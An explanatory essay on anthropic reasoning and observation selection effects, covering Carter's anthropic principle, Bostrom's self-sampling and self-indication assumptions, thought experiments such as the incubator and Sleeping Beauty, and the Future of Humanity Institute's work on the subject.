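# Anthropic Reasoning and Observation Selection Effects at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

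## Observation selection effects and how they came to be studied at Oxford

Anthropic reasoning is a branch of philosophy and probability theory that deals with evidence that depends on someone existing to observe it. Human beings find themselves on a planet that bears life, in a universe old enough to contain stars, as members of a species that has not yet died out. They could hardly have found anything else, and it is hard to say how much they can conclude from these facts. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in the 1970s, and the term is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.

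From 2005 to 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction, simulated worlds, natural catastrophes and the difficulty of building intelligent machines.

### Filters on evidence

A selection effect is a bias caused by the way data are gathered. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, uses the example of a fishing net that cannot hold fish shorter than 20 cm. Someone who catches a hundred fish with it has not learned whether the lake contains shorter ones. The standard historical example is the *Literary Digest*'s forecast of the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine ran a huge postal survey and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.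 The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many poor people, who leaned strongly towards Roosevelt, had neither a phone nor a car.

In these cases the instrument filters the evidence. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, the book that grew out of the thesis, reserves the term "observation selection effect" for a bias that arises because the evidence can only be had where a suitable observer exists. A story Francis Bacon told in 1620 involves missing witnesses but describes an ordinary selection effect. A man was looking at temple paintings of sailors who had prayed and survived shipwreck, and he asked where the paintings were of those who had prayed and drowned. Anyone on shore could have noticed that the drowned sailors were missing.

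Life on Earth is an example of the stricter kind. However rarely intelligent life evolves on planets like this one, anyone who asks how often it does must come from a planet where it evolved, so its evolution here doesn't show that it is common. More data of the same sort would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepath who asks every intelligent being in the cosmos whether life evolved on its home planet. They all answer yes, so the telepath learns nothing about how easily life gets started.

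### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes this exact. It is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. To compare two hypotheses A and B, start from the prior odds, which are the odds one gave before seeing the evidence. Then ask how probable the evidence would be if A were true, and how probable if B were true, and divide the one by the other. The result is the Bayes factor, also called the likelihood ratio. In the form that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches it:

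posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In the lake example, the lake holds no fish shorter than 20 cm under hypothesis A, while half its fish are shorter than that under hypothesis B. The prior odds are 1:1. An angler draws three fish at random, and all three are at least 20 cm long. The probability of this is 1 under A and ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 under B, so the Bayes factor is 8 and the posterior odds are 8:1 in favour of A. Dividing 8 by the total of the odds gives the probability of A, which is 8/(8+1), or about 89 per cent.

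If the angler uses the net that loses short fish, a catch of three long fish is certain on both A and B, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1. A selection effect can change the Bayes factor because it changes how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Sometimes it makes the evidence useless for deciding between them.

The prior odds matter as much as the Bayes factor. In an MIT lecture example, one person in 15,000 has a condition, and a feature of the eye occurs in 70 per cent of those people and in 7 per cent of everyone else. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by ten, but they are still only about 1 to 1,500. Several anthropic arguments involve enormous Bayes factors, and much of the disagreement about these arguments is over which prior odds to use.

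Suppose the cosmos has vastly more than a billion Earth-like planets, and that intelligent life arises either on half of them or on one in a billion. On both hypotheses life almost certainly arises somewhere, and those who wonder about it find themselves where it did. Our existence therefore favors neither hypothesis over the other, so the factor is 1. Bostrom grants that our existence would count against a hypothesis on which life had only one chance in a hundred of arising anywhere, in this case by a factor of a hundred.

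Some philosophers reject the first of these calculations. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White hold that what needs explaining is why life evolved on *this* planet, meaning one particular planet. The chance of that was one half if life arises on half of all Earth-like planets, and one in a billion if it arises on one in a billion. The Bayes factor is then 500 million in favour of the hypothesis that life arises easily, on what looks like the same evidence. Bostrom thinks that they have misread the question. Whoever is right, words like "this" need some care, because the answer can change by a factor of 500 million depending on how one interprets them.

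### Beliefs about one's own place

Philosophers had been studying those words for other reasons. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. Perry had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten his own name, he might even have believed that John Perry was making a mess. He stopped to fix the sack only when he came to think "I am making a mess."

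David Lewis took the point further by imagining two gods. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world but doesn't know which god he is. If a god found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. A familiar comparison is to a complete map that lacks the "you are here" arrow.

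Bayes' rule takes as an input the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis, but doesn't supply that probability. If the evidence is "I am the god on the coldest mountain", applying the rule requires first deciding how probable it was that the speaker would be that god. The rival principles of anthropic reasoning assign this probability differently, so they can give very different Bayes factors for the same evidence.

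### From Carter's principle to Bostrom's book

The problem reached science through cosmology. Bostrom finds early traces of it in Hume, and perhaps the first scientific use of an observation selection effect in Ludwig Boltzmann's 1897 attempt to explain the direction of time, which Bostrom considers a failure. The physicist Robert Dicke used one more successfully in 1961. Physicists had noticed that certain very large, seemingly unrelated numbers in nature were roughly equal, and some, including Paul Dirac, had proposed new laws of physics to explain this.

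Brandon Carter, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), retold Dicke's answer and generalised it. In units that set the basic constants of physics (such as the speed of light and Newton's constant of gravity) to one, the mass *m* of a proton is about 10⁻²⁰, and the age of the universe is about 1/*m*³, or 10⁶⁰, give or take a few powers of ten. The time a typical star takes to burn its hydrogen also works out at about 1/*m*³. Much earlier, stars had not yet made the heavy elements that life seems to need, and much later, few stars will still be shining. Anyone who measures the age of the universe will therefore probably do so when it is about as old as a star gets, which explains the coincidence without new physics.

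Carter concluded that we should expect to see only what is consistent with "the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". He meant this to correct an excessive respect for Copernicus, who had taught astronomers not to assume that they are at the centre of the universe. Some had stretched that lesson into a dogma that our situation cannot be special in any way. Carter (1983) later described his aim as a balanced attitude, halfway between primitive anthropocentrism and its equally unjustifiable opposite.

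The paper gives two versions of the principle. According to the weak version, our position in the universe, in both space and time, must be one that allows observers. Dicke needed only this version. According to the strong version, the universe itself, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to arise at some point. To explain the constants using the strong version, Carter added the idea of a "world ensemble", a large collection of universes with different constants, of which observers see only the habitable few. Carter was lukewarm about this idea and wrote that he would prefer an explanation of the constants from deeper mathematics.

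The strong version caused most of the controversy. *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (Ellis, 2011), written for a reprint of the paper, calls the principle one of the most controversial proposals in cosmology. Part of the controversy was confusion, and Bostrom's chapter *Anthropic Principles* is largely devoted to clearing it up. The chapter counts over thirty different "anthropic principles" in the literature, including one which holds that intelligence must arise and can then never die out. The writer Martin Gardner renamed that one the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. Carter came to regret the name "anthropic" because the reasoning applies to any observers, human or not.

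Others complained that it is a tautology to say observers find themselves only where observers can exist, and that it explains nothing. The philosopher John Leslie agreed that it was a tautology but denied that this made it useless. For example, if three groups of four lions go into a wood and eleven lions come out, the tautology that three fours make twelve helps explain why one should stay out of the wood, since one lion is still there. Leslie also wrote at length on the doomsday argument, which Carter had devised but never published. It uses our place in the order of human births to infer that humanity is likely to end early.

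Bostrom argued that even the sound versions were too weak for the actual universe. On current theories, the cosmos is probably so large that every possible observation gets made somewhere. A black hole could, by chance, emit a brain that has any given experience. Suppose a theory implies that most observers see a sky quite unlike ours. Somewhere in an infinite universe, a freak observer will still see our sky, so the evidence "somebody sees this sky" has a probability of 1 on every theory. The Bayes factor is then always 1, and no observation could count against any cosmology, yet astronomers do test their theories. Bostrom proposed using the self-locating evidence "*we* see this sky", together with the self-sampling assumption, a rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class. If a theory implies that nearly everyone in that class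 would see a different sky, our seeing this one counts heavily against the theory.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson, who knew of no other book-length treatment, praised much of *Anthropic Bias* but thought Bostrom was inconsistent about which evidence to use. In discussing freak observers, Bostrom insists that evidence about what "we" observe overrides evidence about what "somebody" observes, but in explaining why our universe has constants that suit life, he settles for "some universe has them" and sets aside the fact that *this* one does. Manson also offered a counterexample to the general rule of preferring more specific evidence, in which a demographer reads that three named film stars died in one week and estimates the death rate of film stars. Manson argued that the names make the evidence more specific but spoil it for that estimate.

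The example does not seem to work. If all the stars run the same risk, the chance that exactly those three died is a fixed fraction of the chance that exactly three died, whatever the death rate is. The names therefore cancel out of the Bayes factor, and the demographer gets the same estimate with or without them. But the charge of inconsistency does not depend on the example, and it is the same issue that Hacking, Dowe and White had raised about "this planet".

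### What the institute added

All of this happened before FHI existed. The examiners passed Bostrom's thesis on 3 July 2000, the book came out in 2002, and the paper with the simulation argument, on whether we might be living inside a computer simulation, followed in 2003. The book and the simulation paper are Bostrom's best-known works in this field, and people often speak of them, wrongly, as products of the institute. Much of the shorter work also predates the institute. The earliest entries in Bostrom's list, *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*, date from 1999 and include a defence of the doomsday argument in the journal *Mind*. In the thesis, Bostrom thanks two later collaborators, the economist Robin Hanson for comments and the astronomer Milan Ćirković for co-writing a paper from Belgrade while NATO was bombing the city.

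FHI opened in 2005 with money from the author and philanthropist James Martin and was planned to last three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they had to seek grants on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The staff later peaked at around 40. The Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

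Anthropics was never FHI's largest programme, and the institute's members mostly applied the theory to questions about risk. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* that put an upper limit on the rate of planet-destroying disasters, correcting for the fact that nobody would be left to record one. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the idea in 2010 under the name "anthropic shadow", meaning the absence from our past of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing. Their paper won the journal *Risk Analysis*'s prize for the best paper of the year. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to estimate how high humanity's natural extinction rate could be. Sandberg thinks their result is strong evidence that the risks we create ourselves are higher.

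Another group of papers concerned the origin of intelligence. The institute's publication list includes a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on whether the evolution of humans indicates how hard artificial intelligence is to build. In 2021, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and two colleagues argued from the dates of the major steps in evolution on Earth that intelligent life is probably rare. The same year, Hanson, a research associate of the institute, and three co-authors published a model of expanding alien civilisations that builds on similar reasoning. Ćirković, also an associate for many years, wrote several books on why we see no aliens.

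Work on the foundations continued on a smaller scale. Bostrom proposed a new treatment of a standard puzzle about self-locating belief in 2007, and he and Marcin Kulczycki fixed a gap in the simulation argument in 2011. Stuart Armstrong, whom the institute had hired to work on technical AI safety, made the most radical departure. In reports from 2012 and 2017, he argued that searching for the right anthropic probabilities was the wrong place to start, and proposed a decision theory that does not use them.

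Looking back on two decades of this work, Sandberg writes that the ideas offer "tantalizing hope of reducing uncertainty" about unprecedented events but are also philosophically controversial. The claim is modest given that Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that the report is neither complete nor unbiased. In 2024 the field still had no agreed rule for the step that Bayes' rule leaves open.

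All this work concerns both what a person should believe about the world, given that they exist and find themselves where they do, and what they should do. Normally one settles the question of belief first, by working out the odds, and then picks the act with the best prospects. Armstrong's proposal separates the two questions. If it is right, people who cannot agree on how likely they are to be early humans, or simulated ones, may still be able to agree on how to act.

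## The self-sampling assumption and the choice of reference class

Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the probability of self-locating evidence under a theory, which you need to apply Bayes' rule. According to SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. If a theory implies that a tenth of the observers in this class see a red sky, then your probability of seeing a red sky, given that theory, is one tenth.

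In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, Haggstrom (2022) describes a follower of SSA as first assigning a non-anthropic probability to each way the world might be. This is the probability an outsider would give it without using the fact of their own existence in it. The follower then updates on being in this particular body, at this place and time.

Bostrom (2005) gives an example that Carter's principles cannot handle. On some theory there are 100 universes, of which ninety are lifeless, nine contain a million observers each and one contains a billion. Carter's reasoning rules out our being in a lifeless universe but gives no way to judge which of the other ten we are probably in. SSA lets us judge this by counting observers. The big universe has 1,000 million of the 1,009 million observers, so on this theory we should be over 99 per cent confident of living in it. Using SSA does not require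 believing that we were actually selected at random. In *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom objects to a similar rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott partly because Gott's phrase "picked at random" suggests that something did the picking.

### The dungeon

Half of the case for SSA consists of thought experiments, which Bostrom presents in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. In the simplest, a dungeon has one hundred cells with a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the outside of their own cells. Most people say a prisoner should be 90 per cent confident that her cell is blue, as SSA implies.

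If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. By itself, this is a weak argument for being 90 per cent confident of blue, because a rule that happened to list the right colour for each prisoner by name would do better still. Betting prices give a stronger argument. Suppose every prisoner thinks blue and red equally likely, and so will sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if her cell is blue. A bookmaker who buys all hundred tickets pays £50 and collects £90. If the prisoners are all 95 per cent confident of blue, he sells them the tickets at 95p each, takes £95 and pays out £90. He can be sure of a profit from the group at any shared level of confidence except 90 per cent.

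It makes no difference how the prisoners got there, and they could even have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe. They also don't have to live at the same time. In one of John Leslie's examples, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them several centuries later. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one. In a variant, three people are of one sex and five thousand are of the other. A woman who learns only that she is in the experiment should conclude that the large group is probably female, which suggests that men and women belong in the same reference class.

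### The incubator

In all these cases the number of observers is known. The incubator is Bostrom's simplest case where it isn't. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room, Room 1, with one person inside. If it lands heads, it also makes Room 2, with a second person. The rooms are dark, and the occupants know the set-up but not which room they are in. Later an occupant learns that she is in Room 1. (In Bostrom's version the occupants are men, and they find out from the colour of their beards.)

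Under SSA, her credence in heads should be 1/2 while she is in the dark, because the coin is fair and everyone in existence is in one of the rooms on either outcome. Then she learns that she is in Room 1. The probability of this was 1 on tails and 1/2 on heads, because only one of the two observers is in Room 1 on heads. The Bayes factor is 2 in favour of tails, so the odds on tails go from 1:1 to 2:1 and her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

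Bostrom shows that she cannot coherently answer 1/2 at both stages, though many people would prefer to because she has learned nothing about the coin. Finding herself in Room 2 would make her certain of heads, so finding herself in Room 1 must lower her confidence in heads. In the dark she gives a probability of 1/4 to being in Room 2, where her credence in heads would become 1, and 3/4 to being in Room 1, where it would become 1/3. The weighted average is 1/4 + 1/4, or the 1/2 she started with. To finish at 1/2 in Room 1 she would have to start at 2/3, the answer under the rival self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers like oneself.

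Now suppose that on heads the machine puts a rock in Room 2 instead of a person. The occupant of Room 1 could not have been the rock, so learning which room she is in gives her no evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. What she should think about the coin therefore depends on whether whatever would be in Room 2 belongs to her reference class, which includes other people but not rocks. At this point Bostrom leaves harder cases open, including a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, someone who cannot follow the reasoning, and a superintelligent computer.

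The choice of reference class doesn't affect the answer in the dungeon example. If ten of the blue cells hold polar bears, a prisoner who knows she is not a bear should assign probability 80/90 to being in a blue cell, whether or not bears count as observers. The choice does matter when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true.

It can also bring in people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose there are N outsiders, who exist however the coin lands, and the occupant counts them in her reference class. The probability of being in the incubator is then 2/(N+2) on heads and 1/(N+1) on tails, so merely finding herself there favours heads. The probability of being in Room 1 is 1/(N+2) on heads and 1/(N+1) on tails. Her credence in heads works out as follows:

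| Outsiders in the class | Before learning her room | After learning it is Room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 47.4% |
| 98 | 66.4% | 49.7% |

With the same coin and rooms but billions of outsiders, SSA gives almost exactly 2/3 and then 1/2, the same answers as the self-indication assumption.

### Freak observers

Bostrom also argues that science already depends on something like SSA, because without it freak observers would make theories of a vast universe untestable. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* uses the example of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the big bang. Astronomers measure its temperature at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If a rival theory that puts it at 3.1 degrees were right, a few observers would still get 2.7, because they were hallucinating, in a freakishly cool spot, or brains that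 a black hole had emitted a moment earlier.

SSA compares theories by the fraction of observers who would measure 2.7 under each, rather than by whether somebody would. If nearly everyone would measure 2.7 under the standard theory but only one observer in a million would under its rival, our measuring 2.7 favours the standard theory by a factor of about a million. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson objected to Bostrom's general rule about evidence but agreed that the solution has to use the fact that the observation is *ours*.

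Physicists call such chance observers Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium, a state of uniform disorder, and that we live in a region which became orderly by chance. Life needs order, so observers would only see such regions. But small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so if Boltzmann were right, nearly all observers would live in a patch of order much smaller than the one we see. Bostrom uses SSA to turn this standard objection into a calculation, and finds that the evidence should lead even someone who began 99.999999 per cent sure of Boltzmann's theory to reject it.

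A theory could also imply that most observers are freaks, such as randomly assembled brains. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom argues that such a brain would most likely be having a chaotic, psychedelic experience. Orderly memories like ours would be very rare if the theory were true, so having them is evidence against it.

Bostrom motivates SSA with an infinite universe, where it isn't clear what "the fraction of all observers" means. He does the calculation for a huge but finite number of observers, and suggests that the infinite case needs densities of observers instead. Not everyone accepts that fractions of observers settle what one should expect. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the Boltzmann brain problem from opposite sides and leave the reader to decide. One of them believes in a fundamental physical world. The other thinks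 first-person states are fundamental, and argues that no list of facts about the universe, including how many copies of an observer it contains, can by itself fix what that observer should expect to experience next.

### Adam and Eve, UN++ and Quantum Joe

So far SSA has mostly given welcome answers. Bostrom also looked for unwelcome ones and first published them in *The Doomsday Argument Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001). They arise if the reference class contains every intelligent observer who will ever live.

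Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise there will never be anyone else. Biology puts the chance of conception at about one half, but a serpent tells them not to worry about it. The probability of being among the first two humans is 1 if there is no child, and below one in a billion if there is a child and at least two billion people follow. The Bayes factor in favour of no child is therefore over a billion, so under SSA they can be almost certain that Eve will not conceive, as the serpent suggests.

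Adam and Eve then firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily happens one morning in ten thousand. If there would be two billion humans in all should they have the child, the same reasoning gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favor of a deer coming. They can do the same with a pack of cards that Adam has already shuffled, resolving to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. Their resolve seems to make the deer come and, in the card example, to change the past.

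People might conceivably carry out the UN++ case. In 2100 an all-powerful and perfectly stable world government learns of a possible series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening. It resolves that, for each burst that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor. If the factor is 9,000, the odds on a given burst fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 1,000 to 1 against.

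Quantum Joe is alone in the cosmos. He has a device that produces a random digit, each equally likely, and he has wired it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. If it is zero, he will be the only observer who ever exists. Under SSA, Joe should be 99.9 per cent sure of a zero, although he knows that its chance according to quantum physics is 10 per cent.

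Bostrom argues in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* that none of this is magic. To Adam, his resolution is only a sign that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. The sign is also misleading, because if the first humans had tried the trick, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam would have reasoned well but been wrong, like the ten prisoners in red cells when they bet on blue. Someone outside the reference class who knew only what Adam knows about the world would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand.

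Anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that a government will ever carry out the UN++ plan, because either a string of bursts would have to fizzle by coincidence or we would have to be among the very first of an enormous number of people. Joe does not violate David Lewis's principle that one's credence should match the known chances. The principle makes an exception for people with other relevant information, and Joe has such information because he knows his place in the order of births.

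Others have tried to block the results earlier in the argument. Leslie holds that this kind of reasoning works only if the future is as good as settled, so Eve should still worry in an indeterministic world. Bostrom replies that we can suppose Eve's world is deterministic and ask whether the advice is any better. Milan Ćirković objects that Adam could never be certain enough of the set-up. Bostrom suspects that more realistic numbers would only make the oddity smaller and harder to notice.

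Although SSA does not imply psychic powers, it leads Eve to believe, against all the biology she knows, that she will not conceive. Bostrom defends this result but still finds it "deeply counterintuitive".

### Sampling moments instead of people

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom repairs SSA by taking into account information it leaves out. A person knows which observer she is, and usually what stage of her life she has reached. Bostrom therefore changes the unit of sampling to the observer-moment, a short stretch of one observer's experience. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you should treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from those in its reference class.

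Suppose the only observer who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and has such severe amnesia that he never knows how long he has been there. At any time he should be 2/3 confident that he is in the first room. Observer-moments can be any length, provided they are all equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring them by the amount of experience, so that a mind running on a computer at double speed would have twice as many per hour. The Sleeping Beauty problem, about a woman who does not know which day she has woken up on, is related to the two-room case.

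Once the units are moments, one person can belong to different reference classes at different times, and this removes the paradoxes. Suppose each occupant of the incubator spends an hour in the dark and then an hour knowing her room, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. There are then four moments on heads and two on tails. If they all share a class, a moment of knowing that one is in Room 1 is one of four on heads and one of two on tails, so the Bayes factor is again 2 and the credence in heads is again 1/3. But if the moments of knowing that one is in Room 1 form their own class, that class has exactly one member on either outcome, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the occupant's credence in heads stays at 1/2.

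Eve can do the same. If her reference class contains only people who do not yet know whether she will conceive, all its members live at the start of history, whatever happens next. Her being early is therefore no evidence about whether she will conceive, and the chance of a child remains one half.

Bostrom puts this into a general formula, the observation equation. In simplified notation it is:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w) / n(w)

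Here h is a hypothesis and e is everything the reasoner knows at that moment. The sum runs over all possible observer-moments for which both h and e are true. For each one, P(w) is the prior probability of its world, and n(w) is the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to the reasoner's reference class. The constant γ makes the probabilities add to 1. For an occupant who knows she is in Room 1, with all moments in one class, heads contributes 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 and tails contributes 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/3. With the narrow class, each contributes 1/2, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Dividing by n(w) prevents a world from gaining probability just because it has more observers.

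The repair appears to break Bayes' rule. In the dark, the occupant's credence in heads, conditional on being in Room 1, was 1/3. When she learns that she is in Room 1, her credence in heads becomes 1/2. Bostrom answers that she has lost information as well as gained some. Earlier she knew "this moment is an early one", which is no longer true. The word "this" also now refers to a different moment, so her earlier conditional credence does not determine her new credence.

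But the bookmaker from the dungeon could make money from her. In the dark, she would gladly sell him a ticket for 34p that pays £1 if the coin landed heads, with the sale void if she turns out to be in Room 2. Once she learns she is in Room 1, she would gladly buy the ticket back for 49p, losing 15p however the coin landed. People who forget things can be open to such losses without being irrational, but she has forgotten nothing. She has only learned her room, and an hour has passed, which does not normally invalidate what someone has worked out. Anyone persuaded by the betting argument in the dungeon should be uneasy about this.

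### Which class?

Bostrom places limits on which reference classes are acceptable. The tidiest class, which includes only the observer-moments that one cannot tell apart from one's own, is too narrow. Everyone with exactly our evidence measures the background radiation at 2.7 degrees whichever theory is true, so the Bayes factor goes back to 1 and the freak-observer problem returns. The same problem arises in a smaller example with three rooms, where one theory puts people with black beards in two rooms and a person with a white beard in the third, and another theory reverses the numbers. A man with a black beard should surely favour the first theory by 2 to 1, but he can do so only if his class also includes people with white beards. At the other extreme, a class of all observers brings back the Serpent's Advice problem.

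Bostrom suspects that there is no general rule for choosing a class between these limits. He compares the choice to that of prior probabilities, where reasonable people also differ, and concludes that an anthropic argument is rigorous to the extent that it works for every class a reasonable person might choose. The answer to the freak-observer problem does very well by this standard, since it needs a class only slightly wider than the narrowest one. The serpent's argument needs a class that includes people born centuries later who already know how things turned out. The doomsday argument also needs a very inclusive class, so Bostrom considers it much shakier.

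This test is useful even if the repair fails, because it shows which conclusions depend on a contested choice. But the repair mostly replaces the paradoxes with the problem of justifying the choice of reference class. Our class has to include people who measure 3.1 degrees, and Eve's has to exclude people who know that she conceived. Both groups differ from the reasoner in what they have observed, so the repair needs to explain why that difference matters only in Eve's case. *Observation Selection Theory* suggests that a class should consist of people who apply the same rule of reasoning. Bostrom himself sees difficulties in saying when two people are applying the same rule and in testing how well a rule performs, since the test requires probabilities that depend on which rule one has adopted.

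He excludes the later people mainly because including them leads to conclusions he finds incredible, and he admits that someone who can accept those conclusions may keep the universal class. So the theory permits Eve to expect a child but gives her no independent reason to. The comparison with priors is only partly reassuring. People who start with different priors usually come to agree more as evidence comes in, but it is hard to think of anything Eve could observe beforehand that would show which class she is in.

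In his review, Manson wrote that the key problem in applying SSA is identifying the right reference class, and noted that the move to observer-moments gives people more classes to choose from. Bostrom wanted that flexibility, but it also makes it easier to choose a class because it gives the desired answer. Bostrom ends the book by saying that the reference class and the infinite case may hide "deep enigmas".

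In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik proposes that you think of yourself as all your copies at once and judge between hypotheses by their non-anthropic probabilities. You then don't need to ask which copy you are or choose a reference class. But in a large enough universe, such copies exist on every theory, including the theory that the cosmic background radiation is at 3.1 kelvin, so the proposal needs another way to explain why astronomers are right to reject that theory.

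## The self-indication assumption and other rivals

SSA's main rival, the self-indication assumption (SIA), gives the same answers whatever reference class one picks, as long as the class is wide enough. Philosophers usually compare the two using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan but can't tell one awakening from the other. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

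Bostrom (2007) reports in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* that Robert Stalnaker named the Sleeping Beauty puzzle after hearing of similar cases from Arnold Zuboff. It became well known through an exchange between Adam Elga, who answered 1/3, and David Lewis, who answered 1/2.

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure as the incubator, with days in place of rooms. If the reference class is Beauty's awakenings, a follower of SSA gives heads and tails 1/2 each, then splits the half for tails between the two days. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead treats her current awakening as a random sample from all three she might be having, which are equally likely because the coin is fair.

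| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row comes from ruling out Tuesday and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Both assumptions give odd results. Under SIA, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, although she knew all along that she would wake. Under SSA, her credence in heads is 2/3 once she learns it is Monday, even if the researchers have not yet tossed the coin.

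Lewis argued that Sleeping Beauty learns nothing on waking, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Elga argued that if she learns it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, so heads-Monday and tails-Monday must be equally likely. Since she can't tell tails-Monday from tails-Tuesday, he concluded that all three cases are equally likely and that heads has a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. Bostrom finds a gap in each argument. Lewis treats "it is Monday" as evidence about the coin but never explains why "it is no longer Sunday" isn't. Elga relies on an intuition about Monday that Lewis doesn't share.

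Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem without amnesia. A sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. On tails he has one with each woman. On heads he has only one, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has never read. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first or whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then look in the guide and find that your city comes first, your credence should return to 1/2.

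This seems right, and it matches the SIA column. But SSA gives nearly the same answers if the reference class includes the rest of humanity, just as it did in the incubator case with billions of outsiders. The sailor's child is therefore a problem for SSA only with the narrow reference class that the answer 1/2 depends on.

### What SIA is and why people believe it

Under SIA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all possible observers. In practice this means multiplying the non-anthropic probability of each world by the number of observers in it who, for all you know, might be you. In the notation of Bostrom's observation equation, SIA drops the division by n(w):

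P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w)

The sum still includes every possible observer-moment for which h and e are both true, so a world with a thousand such observer-moments contributes a thousand terms.

Bostrom used the name "self-indication assumption" only for the step that favours worlds with more observers, which he then combined with SSA. As GreaterWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* notes, the name now often covers the combination, as it does here. Neal shows why the combination does not depend on the reference class. Suppose the class has C members in some world, and D of them have exactly your evidence. Favouring worlds with more observers multiplies the world's probability by C, and sampling from the class multiplies it by D/C, so the combined factor is D however one defines the class.

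Dennis Dieks first used SIA in 1992 to cancel the doomsday argument, and the physicist Ken Olum later wrote a fuller defence. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) describes a case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, all in numbered rooms. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, this raises your confidence in heads from 50 to 99 per cent. Under SIA, you start out 99 per cent confident of tails, and learning your room number lowers that to 50 per cent.

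Olum compares this with two experiments on a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter draws ten people at random if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are a hundred times more likely to take part if it lands tails, so SIA's figures are correct. In the other, she includes you whichever way the coin lands and then fills the remaining places, so SSA's figures are correct. But at most ten of a thousand participants could have been guaranteed a place in this way. God's coin toss treats everyone alike, so Olum thinks it resembles the random draw.

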